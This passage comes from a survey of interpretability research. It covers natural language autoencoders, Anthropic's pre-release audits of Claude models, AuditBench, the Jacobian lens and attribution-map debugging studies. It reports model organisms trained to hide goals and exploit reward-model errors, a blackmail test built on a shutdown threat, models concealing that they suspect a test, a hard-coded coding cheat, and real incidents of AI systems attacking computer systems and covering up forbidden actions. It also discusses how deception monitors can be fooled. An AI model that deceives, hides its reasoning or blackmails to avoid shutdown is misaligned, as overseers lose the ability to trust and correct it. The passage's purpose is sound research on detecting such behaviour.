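Gao also argues that progress in ambitious work can be measured. Researchers can replace a model's activations with what their explanation predicts and see whether the model still performs well. Every existing technique scores zero on the strictest measures of this sort, but Gao's team has found much simpler circuits (the parts of a network that together produce a behaviour) than researchers could in 2022. One circuit from 2022 contained more than two dozen large components, and Gao's team can now explain behaviours of roughly similar complexity with about half a dozen small ones. However,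 the team got these circuits by training new models to be simple inside, and Gao is only guessing that the approach will extend to existing models.

One commenter doubted that the goal makes sense, because being certain of any answer about a model would require ruling out hidden structure everywhere else in it, and there is too much detail for anyone to do that. If the goal is only to have better evidence than other methods provide, the commenter couldn't see how it differed from the pragmatic programme. The DeepMind team would let results decide, and says it would welcome a complicated method from ambitious research that demonstrably worked on an important task.

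Potts (2025), in *Assessing skeptical views of interpretability research*, defends the field against people who think analysis is a luxury. Potts compares doing AI without theory to structural engineering without models of wind, and lists subjects that once seemed irrelevant, such as number theory before modern encryption. The list leaves out subjects that stayed irrelevant, so it can't show how often such subjects prove useful. Potts has better evidence in cases where analysis led to improvements. In 2013, for example, two researchers used a new attribution method to find an image classifier that beat the best one at the time.

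Potts, a prominent defender of deep theory, was less confident about safety, and wrote in August 2025 that interpretability still had no success story there. When OpenAI's GPT-4o began flattering its users to an extreme degree, people noticed from its behaviour, and the company fixed it by changing the training and the standing instructions. As far as the public knows, nobody used the model's internals. If Potts's livelihood depended on judging a model's risk, Potts would rely on massive adversarial testing of behaviour for now, and invest in interpretability for when such tests start to fail.

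### When the task misleads

Success on a proxy task can stop indicating progress towards the goal the task stands for. The DeepMind team gives the example of a lie detector that catches only models which write something like "I should lie now". It would score very well on a benchmark full of such admissions but miss a model that deceives more carefully. The team recommends continually looking for ways in which success on the task could fail to reflect progress on the goal, testing on different data, and replacing the task when necessary. Amer (2026), in *Balancing Rigor and Utility*, supports the programme but finds this advice inadequate because it doesn't tell researchers how to recognise when a task no longer reflects the goal. Amer calls this gap the central open problem in the framework.

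Anthropic steered Claude Sonnet 4.5 by subtracting a vector built from a single pair of contrasting prompts, and this raised the measured rate of misaligned behaviour. If the researchers had searched for the vector that raised this rate most, they might have found one that simply made the model behave worse. The DeepMind team acknowledges that even the vector the researchers used could contain some concept related to misalignment, though it doubts that this explains the result. Selecting vectors for how well they suppressed the model's recognition of tests made more sense than selecting them for their effect on the misalignment rate. That criterion was still not sufficient, because several vectors stopped the model from mentioning tests without leading to any blackmail.

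Jack Lindsey, whose team did this work, finds objective tasks useful as a final check but not much help before then. The DeepMind team accepts that this approach has worked well for him, but attributes his success partly to good judgement and partly to early access to new models, where there is plenty left to discover. It doubts that most researchers can count on either.

The results of these comparisons can also go out of date. One simple method that works well now is prefilling, in which a researcher writes the first words of a model's answer, such as "My secret plan is", and lets the model continue. A commenter expected prefilling to work less well as models get better at recognising it, so white-box methods that lose to it today might beat it later. The commenter suggested testing this now on a model organism able to recognise prefilling. A defender of the programme accepted model organisms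 for such narrow questions but doubted that open-ended exploration of them would teach much about real models. Neither had data. A loss to a baseline still counts for the model tested, but researchers should repeat the comparison when models change.

Failure on one task may also be weak evidence about a method's other uses. SAEs did poorly when researchers already knew which concept they wanted to detect or change, but Nanda still considers them good for suggesting explanations nobody had thought of. Someone applying the pragmatic approach strictly would judge a method separately for each task.

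The blog post *The Pragmatic Interpretability Trap* (2026) raises a broader worry about judging interpretability research by whether it improves some result, rather than by whether researchers learned something about a model. By that standard, interpretability methods compete with black-box methods, which don't require the extra work of studying a model's internals. If only the winning methods survive, the author expects the field to keep whatever beats the baseline and lose the methods that teach people about models.

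That comparison is fair for someone choosing a tool. A hospital has no reason to pay more for a detector because it was harder to build. The worry is more serious for research, but the DeepMind team partly answers it by treating two kinds of work differently. Researchers who offer a new method have to compare it with baselines, while those who offer an explanation mainly have to make a nontrivial prediction and show that it comes true.

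A proxy task can also test understanding directly. In one exercise, researchers trained a model to have a hidden goal and challenged colleagues, who didn't know the goal, to find it. The DeepMind team admires the exercise but worries that some of the winning approaches might not work on a real hidden goal. Those approaches amounted to clever searching through a set of training documents, a small share of which were obviously suspicious.

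*Scalable End-to-End Interpretability* (2025), a reply to both the DeepMind team and Gao, proposes making such a task the training objective. An AI assistant would learn to predict what another model will do from that model's activations, which it should be able to do well only if it has learned something about how the model works. In one version, the assistant must pass its information through a short list of concepts that people can read. People could then check the assistant's answers by experiment. They would still have to find out whether the concepts mean what they appear to mean, because an assistant can predict well from a concept that people have misunderstood.

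## The case for using imperfect methods now and cross-checking them

Companies already release models that browse the web, run code and work for hours without supervision, and someone has to evaluate each model before release. Some researchers conclude that they can't wait for reliable interpretability methods. They would use the unreliable ones now, because they think a poor view of a model's internals is better than none if other methods confirm what it shows.

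In a statement of priorities dated 3 December 2026, Lindsey explains why Anthropic's interpretability team, which used to work mainly towards a full account of how networks compute, now favours research likely to affect safety work within about 18 months. The team worries that reading a model's output will catch fewer problems, and there is some evidence for this. Anthropic found that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out the steps, and OpenAI reported that GPT-6 Astra's written reasoning is harder to monitor than that of GPT-5.6 Sol. Lindsey also points to incidents in which AI systems attacked real computer systems or tried to cover up forbidden actions. Investigators want to know what led the model to act, and the transcript may not contain the answer.

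The UK government's AI Security Institute agrees in its *Technical primer* (2026) that some of the most useful monitoring techniques could degrade as AI develops. It also cautions that many monitoring techniques are new and that their limits are poorly understood. Evidence that written reasoning is becoming less informative doesn't show that activations are informative, so the urgency argument also needs methods that give investigators some accurate information, and a way to detect when they don't.

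### Turning an activation into text

Anthropic had already used one such method, the natural language autoencoder (NLA), to audit models before release when it published the method in May 2026. The NLA was also used in the case of the unexpected Russian reply that Karvonen and colleagues re-examined. *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni et al., 2026) describes how it works.

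A language model processes text in stages called layers, and each layer produces a long list of numbers for every token. The researchers take the list for one token from one layer, often about two-thirds of the way through the model, and insert it into a fixed prompt where a word would normally go. A modified copy of the model, the verbalizer, processes this prompt and writes a few short paragraphs describing the list, without access to the original text. Another copy, the reconstructor, reads only those paragraphs and tries to reproduce the list.

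If *h* is the original activation, *z* the description and *AR(z)* the reconstruction, the error is ‖*h* − *AR(z)*‖², the sum of the squared differences between the two lists. The researchers average this over many activations and compare it with the error from always guessing the average activation. If guessing the average gives an error of 0.50 and the reconstructor gives 0.15, the NLA explains 1 − 0.15/0.50, or 70%, of the variance. Anthropic's NLAs explained 60 to 80%.

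Both copies learn from the same error. The reconstructor learns by ordinary regression, adjusting its weights to bring its output closer to *h*. The verbalizer learns by reinforcement learning, which makes it more likely to write descriptions that produce good reconstructions. Untrained copies produce nonsense because the verbalizer has never been given an activation in place of a word. The researchers therefore first train both copies on summaries written by Claude Opus 4.5, which they asked to imagine what a language model would be "thinking about" at the end of each passage.

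The error formula doesn't require the description to be true, or even readable. Two copies of a model could develop a private code that lets one rebuild the activation from text that means nothing to people. In some early runs without the summaries, the text became garbled while reconstruction improved. The finished NLAs don't seem to rely on such a code, since paraphrasing the descriptions, shuffling their points or translating them into French made reconstruction only slightly worse.

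NLAs do make things up. The verbalizer is a capable language model and can fill gaps with plausible guesses. Given activations from a text about Korean historical records, it claimed that the text referred to the *Joseon Wangjo Sillok*, which the text never mentioned. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that NLAs made false claims about the input at a substantial rate, which stayed roughly flat during training even as reconstruction improved. The descriptions did become more informative on tests with known answers, such as whether they revealed a user's occupation, though some gains were small. On one classification test, the score for the Opus 4.6 NLA rose from 83% to 86%. A language model that read the original text would probably do well on all these tests, so they can show that an NLA is improving but not that it is needed.

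Because of the false claims, Anthropic's researchers look for broad themes and give more weight to claims that recur across neighbouring tokens. There is some evidence for both habits, since claims about themes were true more often than claims about details, and true claims recurred more often than false ones. But the researchers could only establish this for claims about the input, which they could compare with the text. They can only guess whether the same habits help with claims about what the model was thinking, which are the claims an auditor wants.

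### The audit of Claude Opus 4.6

While auditing Claude Opus 4.6 before release, Anthropic noticed that it sometimes ignored its tools' results. In one test, researchers gave it a sum whose answer was 491 and a calculator program rigged to return 492. Opus reported 491 and didn't mention the conflict. The NLA descriptions suggested that Opus had worked out 491 before using the tool and then gone back to its own answer.

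The researchers checked this with an attribution graph, which estimates how much different SAE latents contribute to a particular output. A latent for numbers ending in 91 was active while Opus was still reading the question, and it influenced the final answer more than the tool's result did. This supports the account of where 491 came from. But the NLA descriptions also mentioned deception at the token where Opus gave its answer. The researchers interpreted this as Opus registering the mismatch rather than planning to deceive, because they would expect a plan to produce earlier mentions of deception and found none. That interpretation may be right, but the graph provides little evidence either way.

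The Russian reply had better corroboration. The user had written in English and mentioned vodka, but the NLA descriptions referred to Russian before the word "vodka" appeared, and Opus still answered in Russian when the researchers changed it to "champagne". In five transcripts, each switching to a different language, the descriptions named the right language well before the switch and hardly ever named other foreign languages. The researchers suspected faulty training data and later found it.

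So the finding was probably correct. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues also argue that it would have been hard to think of a question that led to the same observation, but the guesses Karvonen and colleagues collected are evidence against this.

In an experiment outside the audit, the researchers tested a description by changing it. They asked Opus for a random odd number, but included a line of code in its instructions that rewarded even ones. Opus almost always gave an even number and never mentioned the reward, but the NLA descriptions mentioned it. The researchers edited the descriptions to say that even numbers were penalised, used the reconstructor to convert the original and edited versions into activations, and added the difference to Opus's activations at one token. Opus then gave odd numbers more often than when they added a random vector.

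The comparison with a random vector matters because almost any large disturbance might change an answer. The edit also didn't include an instruction to say an odd number, so the result is decent evidence that the description had captured something Opus was using. But the original behaviour depended on small details of the prompt, and the researchers apparently couldn't reproduce it through Anthropic's public service.

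### Suspicions the model doesn't mention

Findings about whether a model believes it is being tested are the hardest to corroborate. In one safety test, Opus learns that an engineer plans to shut it down and is having an affair, which gives it a chance to blackmail him. In one run, Opus did not blackmail him, and its written reasoning never mentioned a test. But an NLA description of its activations read "this feels like a constructed scenario designed to manipulate me".

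To measure this more widely, Fraser-Taliente and colleagues took descriptions at 50 random tokens in each transcript and had a language model judge whether any showed awareness of a test. By this measure, Opus showed awareness of a test on 26% of problems from a popular coding benchmark, in 16% of runs of a test for destructive actions, and in under 1% of ordinary conversations, according to Anthropic's summary of the research, *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026). In the destructive-action runs, Opus never said it suspected a test.

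Nobody can directly check what Opus believed, so the researchers tested the measure by changing things that should affect that belief. They compared tests with real use, rewrote test prompts to sound more natural, and steered Opus towards or away from the idea of being tested. The measure moved in the expected direction each time, though some of the differences after rewriting were too small to distinguish from chance.

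These checks are weaker than they look. Tests and real conversations differ in wording, and the verbalizer's output might reflect a benchmark's format whether or not Opus had inferred anything from it. Rewriting a prompt removes the format along with the suspicion, so it can't separate the two. Steering avoids that problem, but if researchers add a vector for "this is a test" to the activations, a tool that reads activations should report it even if the model's reasoning doesn't use it.

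In one test, Opus often did voice its suspicion, and the NLA measure came out lower than a count of the suspicion in its written responses. This is partly because 50 tokens are a small sample of a long response, but even descriptions of tokens right next to the stated suspicion didn't mention it. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues therefore use the measure to compare tests, not to estimate how often Opus is suspicious. They prefer NLAs to the simpler method of asking Opus afterwards whether the conversation was a test, because a model might lie or might work out the answer only when asked. Both are good reasons, but a comparison of the two methods would be more persuasive.

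*A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* recounts an experiment in which Anthropic used steering to weaken Claude Sonnet 4.5's suspicion that it was being tested, to see how the model would behave without it. The measured rate of misaligned behaviour rose from 0% to roughly 8%, but steering could have this effect simply by damaging the model. Some steering vectors stopped Sonnet from mentioning tests without leading to blackmail. These are a partial control, since they show that this kind of steering doesn't always make the model misbehave.

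The later work on Opus 4.6 gives some independent support for steering of this kind. On three tests where Opus had shown suspicion, steering away from the idea of a test reduced both the NLA measure and the suspicions Opus wrote down. The drop in written suspicions is more useful evidence because it doesn't depend on the verbalizer.

How much corroboration the Sonnet result needs depends on how Anthropic uses it. Anthropic can conclude that the original 0% was too reassuring as long as it believes that weakening the suspicion caused part of the increase. It would need much more corroboration to use 8% as an estimate of how Sonnet behaves in the world.

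### Two benchmarks with different answers

Case studies can't show how often these tools help an auditor. *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) measured this on 56 versions of the open model Llama 3.3 70B, each trained to have one of 14 hidden behaviours. One version favoured Russia's interests in policy discussions, and another invented citations about AI safety. The researchers taught each behaviour through either example conversations or documents describing it, then trained the models not to confess, using a milder or a stronger method.

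An AI agent, Claude Haiku 4.5, investigated each model 16 times with each set of tools. A run counted as a success if any of the agent's ten final guesses described the hidden behaviour. With ordinary conversation alone, the agent succeeded in 35.5% of runs. The best tool, which doesn't use activations, raised this to 58.0%. It has a helper model write many varied openings, which the target continues as plain text outside the chat format, and the agent reads all the results. Two similar tools reached 53.2% and 51.6%.

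The five white-box tools included sparse autoencoders (SAEs), two kinds of steering, and activation oracles, which are language models trained to answer questions about activations. The tools' average effect depended on how the researchers had trained the target model.

| How the target learned its behaviour | Training against confession | Effect of white-box tools on success rate |
|---|---|---|
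| Documents | Milder | Up from 40.2% to 46.9% |
| Conversations | Milder | Less than one point |
| Documents | Stronger | Down 3.5 points |
| Conversations | Stronger | Down 3.8 points |

Each group contains 14 models, so the average effect across all 56 is within half a point of zero. One tool steered the target towards honesty, and success fell to 22.3%. The steered models often admitted to faults they didn't have, and the agent spent its time following up these false confessions. This suggests that an imperfect look inside a model can be worse than none. The agent could have cross-checked the confessions by talking to the unsteered model, but checking took effort that would have been better spent elsewhere.

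Good evidence didn't always help the agent either. One model cheated on programming problems by hard-coding the expected answers, and SAEs surfaced a latent about the problems' input and output formats. The agent still asked general questions about coding and missed the cheating. On some models that were secretly sceptical of AI regulation, the agent succeeded in 1 run out of 16 without SAEs and 8 with them, but it succeeded in 15 with each of two black-box tools.

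NLAs were not part of AuditBench, and they did better on a different test. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues used a version of Claude Haiku 3.5 with a more elaborate flaw. It had read documents about an invented Oxford study, which listed 52 errors supposedly common to reward models, the systems that score a model's answers during training. Researchers then trained it to exploit most of these errors and hide the fact, for instance by putting chocolate in recipes. An AI agent had to work out that the model knew its odd habits exploited documented errors. Without access to the training data, agents with NLAs succeeded 12 to 15% of the time. Agents without NLAs succeeded less than 3% of the time, even with other interpretability tools. (SAEs had helped with this model in a 2025 audit, but later work found that they needed training data that included the invented documents.)

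The two results conflict less than they seem to. AuditBench scores an agent on finding a behaviour, whereas the Haiku test scores it on finding the cause behind many behaviours. NLAs didn't significantly increase the number of odd habits that agents found in Haiku, but they helped agents connect the chocolate to reward models, a kind of help AuditBench doesn't measure.

The Haiku test also uses one model with one flaw. The model learned about the flaw from documents, and AuditBench showed clear white-box gains only on models that had learned from documents. The researchers read activations from a layer where earlier work had found signs of the reward-model idea. When they used a later layer, the NLA output mentioned individual habits but never the idea behind them. An auditor of an unfamiliar model wouldn't know which layer to choose.

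The verbalizer began as a copy of the flawed Haiku, so it had also been trained on text about the Oxford study. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues think that NLA training draws out this knowledge. If so, some of the success may come from training the copy to reveal what it had already learned, and less from reading the original model's activations. Researchers could test this by giving the same verbalizer activations from an ordinary Haiku and checking whether it still mentions reward models. An auditor might accept information that came from the copy, but NLAs would then have to compete with methods that take less effort, such as the prompting tools that performed best in AuditBench. Neither benchmark compares NLAs with those tools on the same models.

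Even at the better success rate of 13%, most audits fail. Ten runs would produce one or two correct reports on average, and somebody would have to recognise them among eight or nine wrong ones. In another version of the Haiku test, agents could search the text containing the invented documents. They often found the cause almost at once, and NLAs added nothing.

### Repairing a method after its release

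People who favour early use can also argue that a method improves faster once others use it. One example is the Jacobian lens, which Anthropic's interpretability team introduced in 2026. It turns activations from the middle of a model into a list of words meant to name the concepts the model is working with.

The logit lens, an older method, treats a middle layer's activations as if they came from the last layer and applies the model's usual final step, which converts activations into scores for words. This can go wrong if earlier layers represent things differently from the last one. The Jacobian lens first translates the middle layer's activations into the last layer's representation. A Jacobian is a table of how much each number in one layer would change if each number in an earlier layer changed slightly. Anthropic averaged these tables over many token positions to get one fixed translation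 for each layer.

Other researchers soon tested the new lens. *A Review of Anthropic's Global Workspace Paper* repeated the main experiments on the open model Qwen 3.6 27B. It supports the original paper's central claims and rates the lens as useful but limited, mainly for suggesting hypotheses during audits. *J-Lens a failed replication on GPT-2* compared the new lens with the logit lens on two versions of GPT-2. On the smaller version, the new lens did worse at all 11 layers. On the larger, it did better at only one layer of 23, with a rank of 220 against 221. GPT-2 is tiny by current standards, so the new lens may still work on larger models, but it does not improve on the logit lens everywhere.

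*R-lens* reports a fault that matters more to an auditor. In early layers, the original lens's word lists were often noisy, and it missed some relevant concepts entirely. These errors were reduced by changing how the Jacobians were calculated. Ayonrinde and Lindsey (2026), in *Circuits Updates*, adopted that change and also stopped giving every token position equal weight in the average, since the Jacobians at some positions were mostly noise. Their version, the J++ lens, groups similar activations, calculates a separate average for each group, and learns how much weight to give each one. In practice, this mostly discards the bad groups. On their tests, the J++ lens revealed the intermediate steps of a model's reasoning more reliably than either earlier lens.

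Publishing the method early helped here, since outsiders found a fault and supplied part of the repair. The J++ lens has the same form as the original, so anyone who kept their activations can run the new lens on them. But a repair doesn't correct decisions that people have already made. An auditor might have used the original lens on an early layer, found no sign that the model suspected a test, and recorded that it didn't suspect one. The lens might have missed the concept with no indication in the output, leaving the auditor with no lead to check. Using the lens only to find leads would have been much less risky, because checking them would expose the false ones.

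There are now many variants of the logit lens. *The logit lens zoo* (mischief, 2026), a guide to these variants, recommends a benchmark called WorkspaceBench for the kinds of task they should do well on. A shared benchmark is useful because people who repair a method otherwise tend to judge the repair on their own tests.

### When agreement counts as evidence

Agreement between two methods adds evidence only if the second would probably have disagreed had the first been wrong. Suppose one in ten of an auditor's hypotheses is true, and a tool supports 80% of the true ones and 20% of the false ones. A hypothesis the tool supports has a 31% chance of being true. If a second tool is just as accurate and makes its mistakes independently, its support raises the chance to 64%. If the second tool always makes the same mistakes as the first, the chance stays at 31%. If it repeats 60% of the first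 tool's false alarms, the chance rises only to 37%.

Nobody has measured these rates for real audits, but we can see where methods might share mistakes. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found strong agreement between NLA descriptions and SAE latents. Both methods learn to reconstruct activations from the same model, and activations contain a lot of information about the input. They could therefore agree that a model is "thinking about" Korean history only because the text is about Korean history. The agreement was also hard to measure because NLA claims tend to be more specific than SAE latents. For example, an SAE latent for deception can't confirm an NLA's claim that a model planned to deceive a particular user.

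The attribution graph in the audit of Opus 4.6 was somewhat more independent. It relied on SAE latents, but it also estimated their effect on the answer, which the NLA had not done. If Opus had ignored its own calculation and made up 491, the graph should have looked different.

Evidence from outside the model is better still. Whether the training data contains faulty examples doesn't depend on what a verbalizer writes. But a huge training set may contain examples that fit many wrong hypotheses, so removing the faulty examples, retraining, and seeing whether the Russian replies stop would be more convincing. Changing "vodka" to "champagne" was a smaller test of the same sort. The result could have contradicted the researchers' interpretation, and it didn't depend on any interpretability method.

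Corroboration doesn't remove the problem of hand-picked examples, because every published case can be correct even if most of the tool's leads were wrong. To show how often the leads are right, researchers would have to record each one before checking it and report the failures too.

Cross-checking also takes time, and some jobs allow more of it than others. An investigator studying one incident may have days to compare methods. But Lindsey also wants to deploy white-box monitors that catch misbehaviour as it happens, and people can't investigate every alarm separately before deciding whether to stop the model. NLAs are poorly suited to this kind of monitoring because they generate about 500 tokens for each activation they describe and become impractical on transcripts longer than about ten thousand tokens. Before relying on a monitor that uses little enough compute to run all the time, people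 would need to measure how often it raises false alarms and how much misbehaviour it misses.

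## Do attribution maps help people find faults in a model?

Attribution maps are much older than the methods Anthropic uses in its audits, so researchers have had more time to test them. Baehrens and colleagues used gradients to explain individual classifications in 2010, and in 2013 Simonyan and colleagues applied the idea to image networks. The resulting maps were popular well before anyone measured what people could do with them.

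### How a map is made

The simplest attribution map is a gradient. An image network turns a picture *x* into a score *S*(*x*) for a label such as "dog". The gradient map is

*E*(*x*) = ∂*S*(*x*)/∂*x*

which gives each pixel a number for how fast the dog score would change if that pixel became slightly brighter. If a tiny model computed 3*x*₁ + 0.5*x*₂ from two pixels, the map would be 3 for the first pixel and 0.5 for the second. In a deep network, the numbers hold only for very small changes to one particular picture. When the network is already confident, small changes may hardly matter, and the gradient can be close to zero even on the pixels that made it confident.

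Several variants try to fix this or produce a cleaner picture. SmoothGrad averages the gradients of many noisy copies of the image. Integrated gradients adds up gradients along a path from a blank image to the real one, then multiplies the total by the difference between the two images. Guided backpropagation discards negative values as it works backwards through the network, which gives sharp outlines. Grad-CAM uses a late layer of the network and produces a map of coarse blobs.

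LIME, which explains a prediction by altering the input, needs no access to the model's internals. Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016), in *Why Should I Trust You?*, introduced it. For a photo, LIME greys out random selections of patches, runs the classifier on each altered photo, and fits a simple formula *g* that adds up a weight for every patch still visible. It chooses the *g* that minimises

Σ π(*z*) · (*f*(*z*) − *g*(*z*′))² + Ω(*g*)

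Here *f*(*z*) is the classifier's probability for the altered photo *z*, and *z*′ lists the patches that remain visible. The term π(*z*) = exp(−*D*(*x*, *z*)²/σ²) gives more weight to altered photos that are closer to the original *x*, where *D* is the distance between them and σ sets how quickly the weight falls with distance. Ω(*g*) penalizes complexity, in practice by limiting how many patches the explanation can use.

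In an invented example, a photo has two patches, an animal's face and some snow. A classifier gives "wolf" a probability of 0.90 with both visible, 0.30 with the snow greyed out, 0.85 with the face greyed out, and 0.25 with neither visible. The formula 0.25 + 0.60 × snow + 0.05 × face, where each patch counts as 1 if visible and 0 if greyed out, fits all four results exactly, so LIME would highlight the snow. Ribeiro and colleagues pointed out that this procedure can't reveal some faults, such as a classifier labelling any sepia photo "retro", because no patch is responsible for the label.

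### The husky in the snow

Ribeiro and colleagues proposed LIME from the start as a practical tool for deciding whether to trust a prediction, choosing between classifiers and improving bad ones. In their best-known experiment, they deliberately trained a bad classifier to tell wolves from huskies. They picked 20 photos in which every wolf had snow behind it and no husky did, and trained a logistic regression, a simple kind of classifier, on features that Google's Inception network extracted from the photos. On 60 further photos, the classifier predicted "wolf" whenever there was snow or a light background at the bottom, whatever the animal looked like.

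The researchers showed ten of a classifier's predictions to 27 graduate students who had taken a course in machine learning. Eight predictions were correct, and the two mistakes were a husky in snow and a wolf without snow. The students said whether they trusted the classifier and how they thought it told huskies from wolves. Then they saw the same photos with LIME's explanations and answered again. The number who trusted the classifier fell from 10 to 3, and the number who mentioned snow or the background rose from 12 to 25.

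Ribeiro and colleagues took this as evidence that explanations help people see when not to trust a classifier, and why, though they noted that the sample was small. The study also had no group that looked at the photos twice without explanations, so part of the change could have come from the second look. Nearly half the students had thought of the snow before seeing any explanation, probably because the two mistakes pointed to it.

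Later accounts have exaggerated the LIME experiment by Ribeiro and colleagues. Even *Post Hoc Explanations May Be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation* (Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues, 2022) describes it as showing that an Inception-V3 model relied on snow, when Inception only supplied the classifier's features. A reader of that description might think LIME had found an unsuspected fault in a leading network, which Ribeiro and colleagues never claimed.

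Their experiments with text are less famous but provide better evidence. A classifier that sorted newsgroup posts into Christian and atheist ones correctly labelled 94% of unseen posts, but only 57.3% of web pages about the same subjects. LIME showed that the classifier relied on words such as "Posting", which have nothing to do with religion. Nobody had planted this fault, and many researchers had published classifiers for these posts without noticing that they wouldn't work elsewhere. Ribeiro and colleagues asked online workers with no expertise in machine learning to delete highlighted words that seemed irrelevant. After three rounds, each taking a worker less than four minutes, the retrained classifiers did much better on the web pages.

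So LIME's explanations can lead people to a real fault and help them fix it. But "Posting" appeared in 22% of the training posts, and 99% of those were in the atheism class. Anyone listing the words that occur almost entirely in one class would have found it without running the classifier. Ribeiro and colleagues compared LIME with other ways of explaining the classifier, but not with a word count.

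### Maps that hardly depend on the model

By 2018 there were many attribution methods, and researchers often judged them by how sensible their maps looked. In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2018), Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues tested whether attribution maps, also called saliency maps, depended on the model at all. They replaced a trained network's weights with random ones, layer by layer from the output back, and recomputed the map each time. Random weights destroy what the network has learned, so a map that explains that learning should change.

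"Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps" also tested attribution maps by shuffling the labels in the training data and training a new network until it had memorised more than 95% of them. This network could only guess the labels of new pictures. If its maps looked like those of a network trained on the correct labels, they could not be explaining how the pictures related to the labels.

The plain gradient and Grad-CAM passed both tests. Guided backpropagation failed, as did a version of Grad-CAM that includes it. Their maps barely changed however many layers the researchers randomised, and they resembled the output of an edge detector, a filter that marks sharp changes in brightness without using a network. In a photo of a bird, the bird's edges tend to be where people expect a good classifier's evidence to be, so a map of the edges looks like a good explanation.

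When the model's top layers were randomised, integrated gradients scrambled which pixels counted for the label and which counted against it. But people often view these maps without the plus and minus signs, and without them the bird was still recognisable after several blocks of layers had random weights. The method multiplies the gradient by the image, so the image shows through even if the gradient is noise.

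A map can pass the check and still be wrong, because passing shows only that the map depends on the model's weights. Failing may also be weaker evidence than it seems, because a method's result depends partly on the pictures used. *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) changed the task, using pictures that contained several objects, only one of which determined the label. It reports that both the plain gradient and guided backpropagation then highlighted the correct object and gave visibly different maps for a random network. Researchers still use the original check. *Disentangling Visual Transformers* (2025), for example, applies it to a new kind of map.

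### Four kinds of planted fault

A method that passes these checks may still be no use for debugging. In *Debugging Tests for Model Explanations*, Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2020) planted faults in image networks and tested whether attribution maps exposed them. They sorted the faults by where each one was introduced.

| Where the fault enters | Example | What the maps showed |
|---|---|---|
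| Training data | Backgrounds that give away the label | Most maps highlighted the background |
| Training data | Wrong labels on a tenth of the images | Maps looked much the same as with correct labels |
| Model | Weights accidentally reset | Several methods gave almost unchanged maps |
| Input | Pictures unlike the training data | Maps often looked normal |

For the background fault, the researchers trained a network to tell birds from dogs after pasting every bird onto a sky and every dog onto a bamboo forest. They confirmed that it had learned to use the backgrounds by showing it backgrounds with no animals. It labeled 97% of these with the animal that had appeared on that type of background in training.

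They then compared the maps from 15 attribution methods with two versions of the right answer. They measured visual similarity on a scale where identical maps score 1 and a random map scores almost 0. The strict version put all the importance on the background and none on the animal. Thirteen methods scored between 0.44 and 0.70 against it, and the other two scored below 0.08. The relaxed version adjusted the strict one using the map that each method gave for the background alone. Scores against this version ranged from 0.78 to 0.98.

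The relaxed scores are less impressive than they look because each method's target was based partly on its own output. A high score mainly shows that adding an animal hardly changed the map. One method, VarGrad, came first on the relaxed version with 0.98 but second to last on the strict one. Still, most of the methods did assign a lot of importance to the background.

Attribution maps failed to reveal wrong labels in the training data. Adebayo and colleagues computed the map for a training image twice, once with a network trained on the correct label and once with a network trained on the wrong one. The similarity between the two maps was between 0.73 and 0.99 for every method. This is unsurprising, since a dog is in the same part of the picture whether it is labelled "dog" or "bird". A method that ranks training images by their influence on the model did better in a small trial with 50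 wrongly labelled images, though on average someone would have had to check 11% of the training set to find one.

The researchers also asked 54 people, most of whom had some experience of machine learning, to act as quality testers for a company selling animal classifiers. This test used a different network, which identified ten breeds of dog. Participants saw photos with the model's predictions and one of three kinds of map, then rated the model's readiness for sale from 1 to 5. They judged a normal model, one with a reset layer, one that had learned from random labels, one given unfamiliar breeds, and one that had learned to identify breeds by the background, such as a canyon for beagles.

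Participants firmly rejected the models with random labels or a reset layer, and the model facing unfamiliar breeds, but mostly because the predicted breeds were wrong. The background model was the real test of the maps. A majority of participants said that its maps did not highlight what they expected, yet they did not firmly reject it. Its median ratings were 2 with the gradient, 2 with SmoothGrad and 3 with integrated gradients, compared with 4, 4 and 3 for the normal model.

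Two kinds of map may have helped, but with integrated gradients the average rating was a little higher for the background model (3.05) than for the normal one (2.81). Because no group judged the models without maps, the study can't separate the maps' effect on the lower ratings from the effect of seeing odd images, such as a beagle pasted onto a canyon.

In the reviews of *Debugging Tests for Model Explanations* (2020) published by the machine-learning conference NeurIPS, one reviewer pointed out that participants seemed able to choose only one reason for each rating. Someone who noticed both a wrong breed prediction and a strange map would probably have given the prediction as the reason, so the finding that people relied on predictions may understate their use of the maps. The reviewer suggested showing only correct predictions. Another reviewer remarked that many papers cite debugging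 as their main motivation, but few test whether their methods help with it.

### Faults that nobody suspects

In the 2020 experiments, the researchers knew what to look for. The 2022 study by Adebayo and colleagues tested whether maps can reveal a shortcut that the user doesn't already suspect. It used hand X-rays, knee X-rays and dog photos. The planted signals were a hospital tag, a pattern of stripes, and a blurred background that people would find hard to see. Each signal appeared only with one label.

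The researchers didn't assume that a network had learned the shortcut. They took images without the signal that the network had put in other classes, added the signal, and counted how many moved into the class linked to it. For a network *f*, a signal *s* and a linked class *j*, the score is

P( *f*(*x* + *s*) = *j* | *f*(*x*) ≠ *j* )

If the tag's appearance moved 90 of 100 such images into a hand X-ray network's "pre-puberty" class, the network's score would be 0.9. The study counted a network as relying on the signal if it scored above 0.85, and as normal if it scored below 0.1 for every signal and class.

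Three measures then compared the maps, again by visual similarity:

- **Known signal:** the faulty network's map of an image with the signal, compared with an ideal map that marks only the signal. A high score is good.
- **Cause for concern:** the faulty network's map of a clean image, compared with a normal network's map of it. A high score means that the map gives no warning.
- **False alarm:** the normal network's map of an image with the signal, compared with the faulty network's map of it. A high score means that the map could incriminate a sound network.

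When the user knew about the tag and had images containing it, the maps usually marked it. The known-signal scores for the tag were 0.65 to 0.81 on hand X-rays. The scores for the blur were only 0.13 to 0.35 across the three tasks, so knowing about a fault didn't help much if the fault wasn't visible.

The maps also marked the tag when the network didn't rely on it. The researchers reported how closely a normal network's map resembled the ideal map for a faulty one, which allows a direct comparison:

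| Similarity to a map marking only the tag | Gradient | SmoothGrad | Integrated gradients | Guided backpropagation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hands: network relies on tag | 0.65 | 0.66 | 0.67 | 0.81 |
| Hands: normal network | 0.56 | 0.53 | 0.46 | 0.61 |
| Knees: network relies on tag | 0.51 | 0.49 | 0.47 | 0.76 |
| Knees: normal network | 0.42 | 0.48 | 0.41 | 0.63 |
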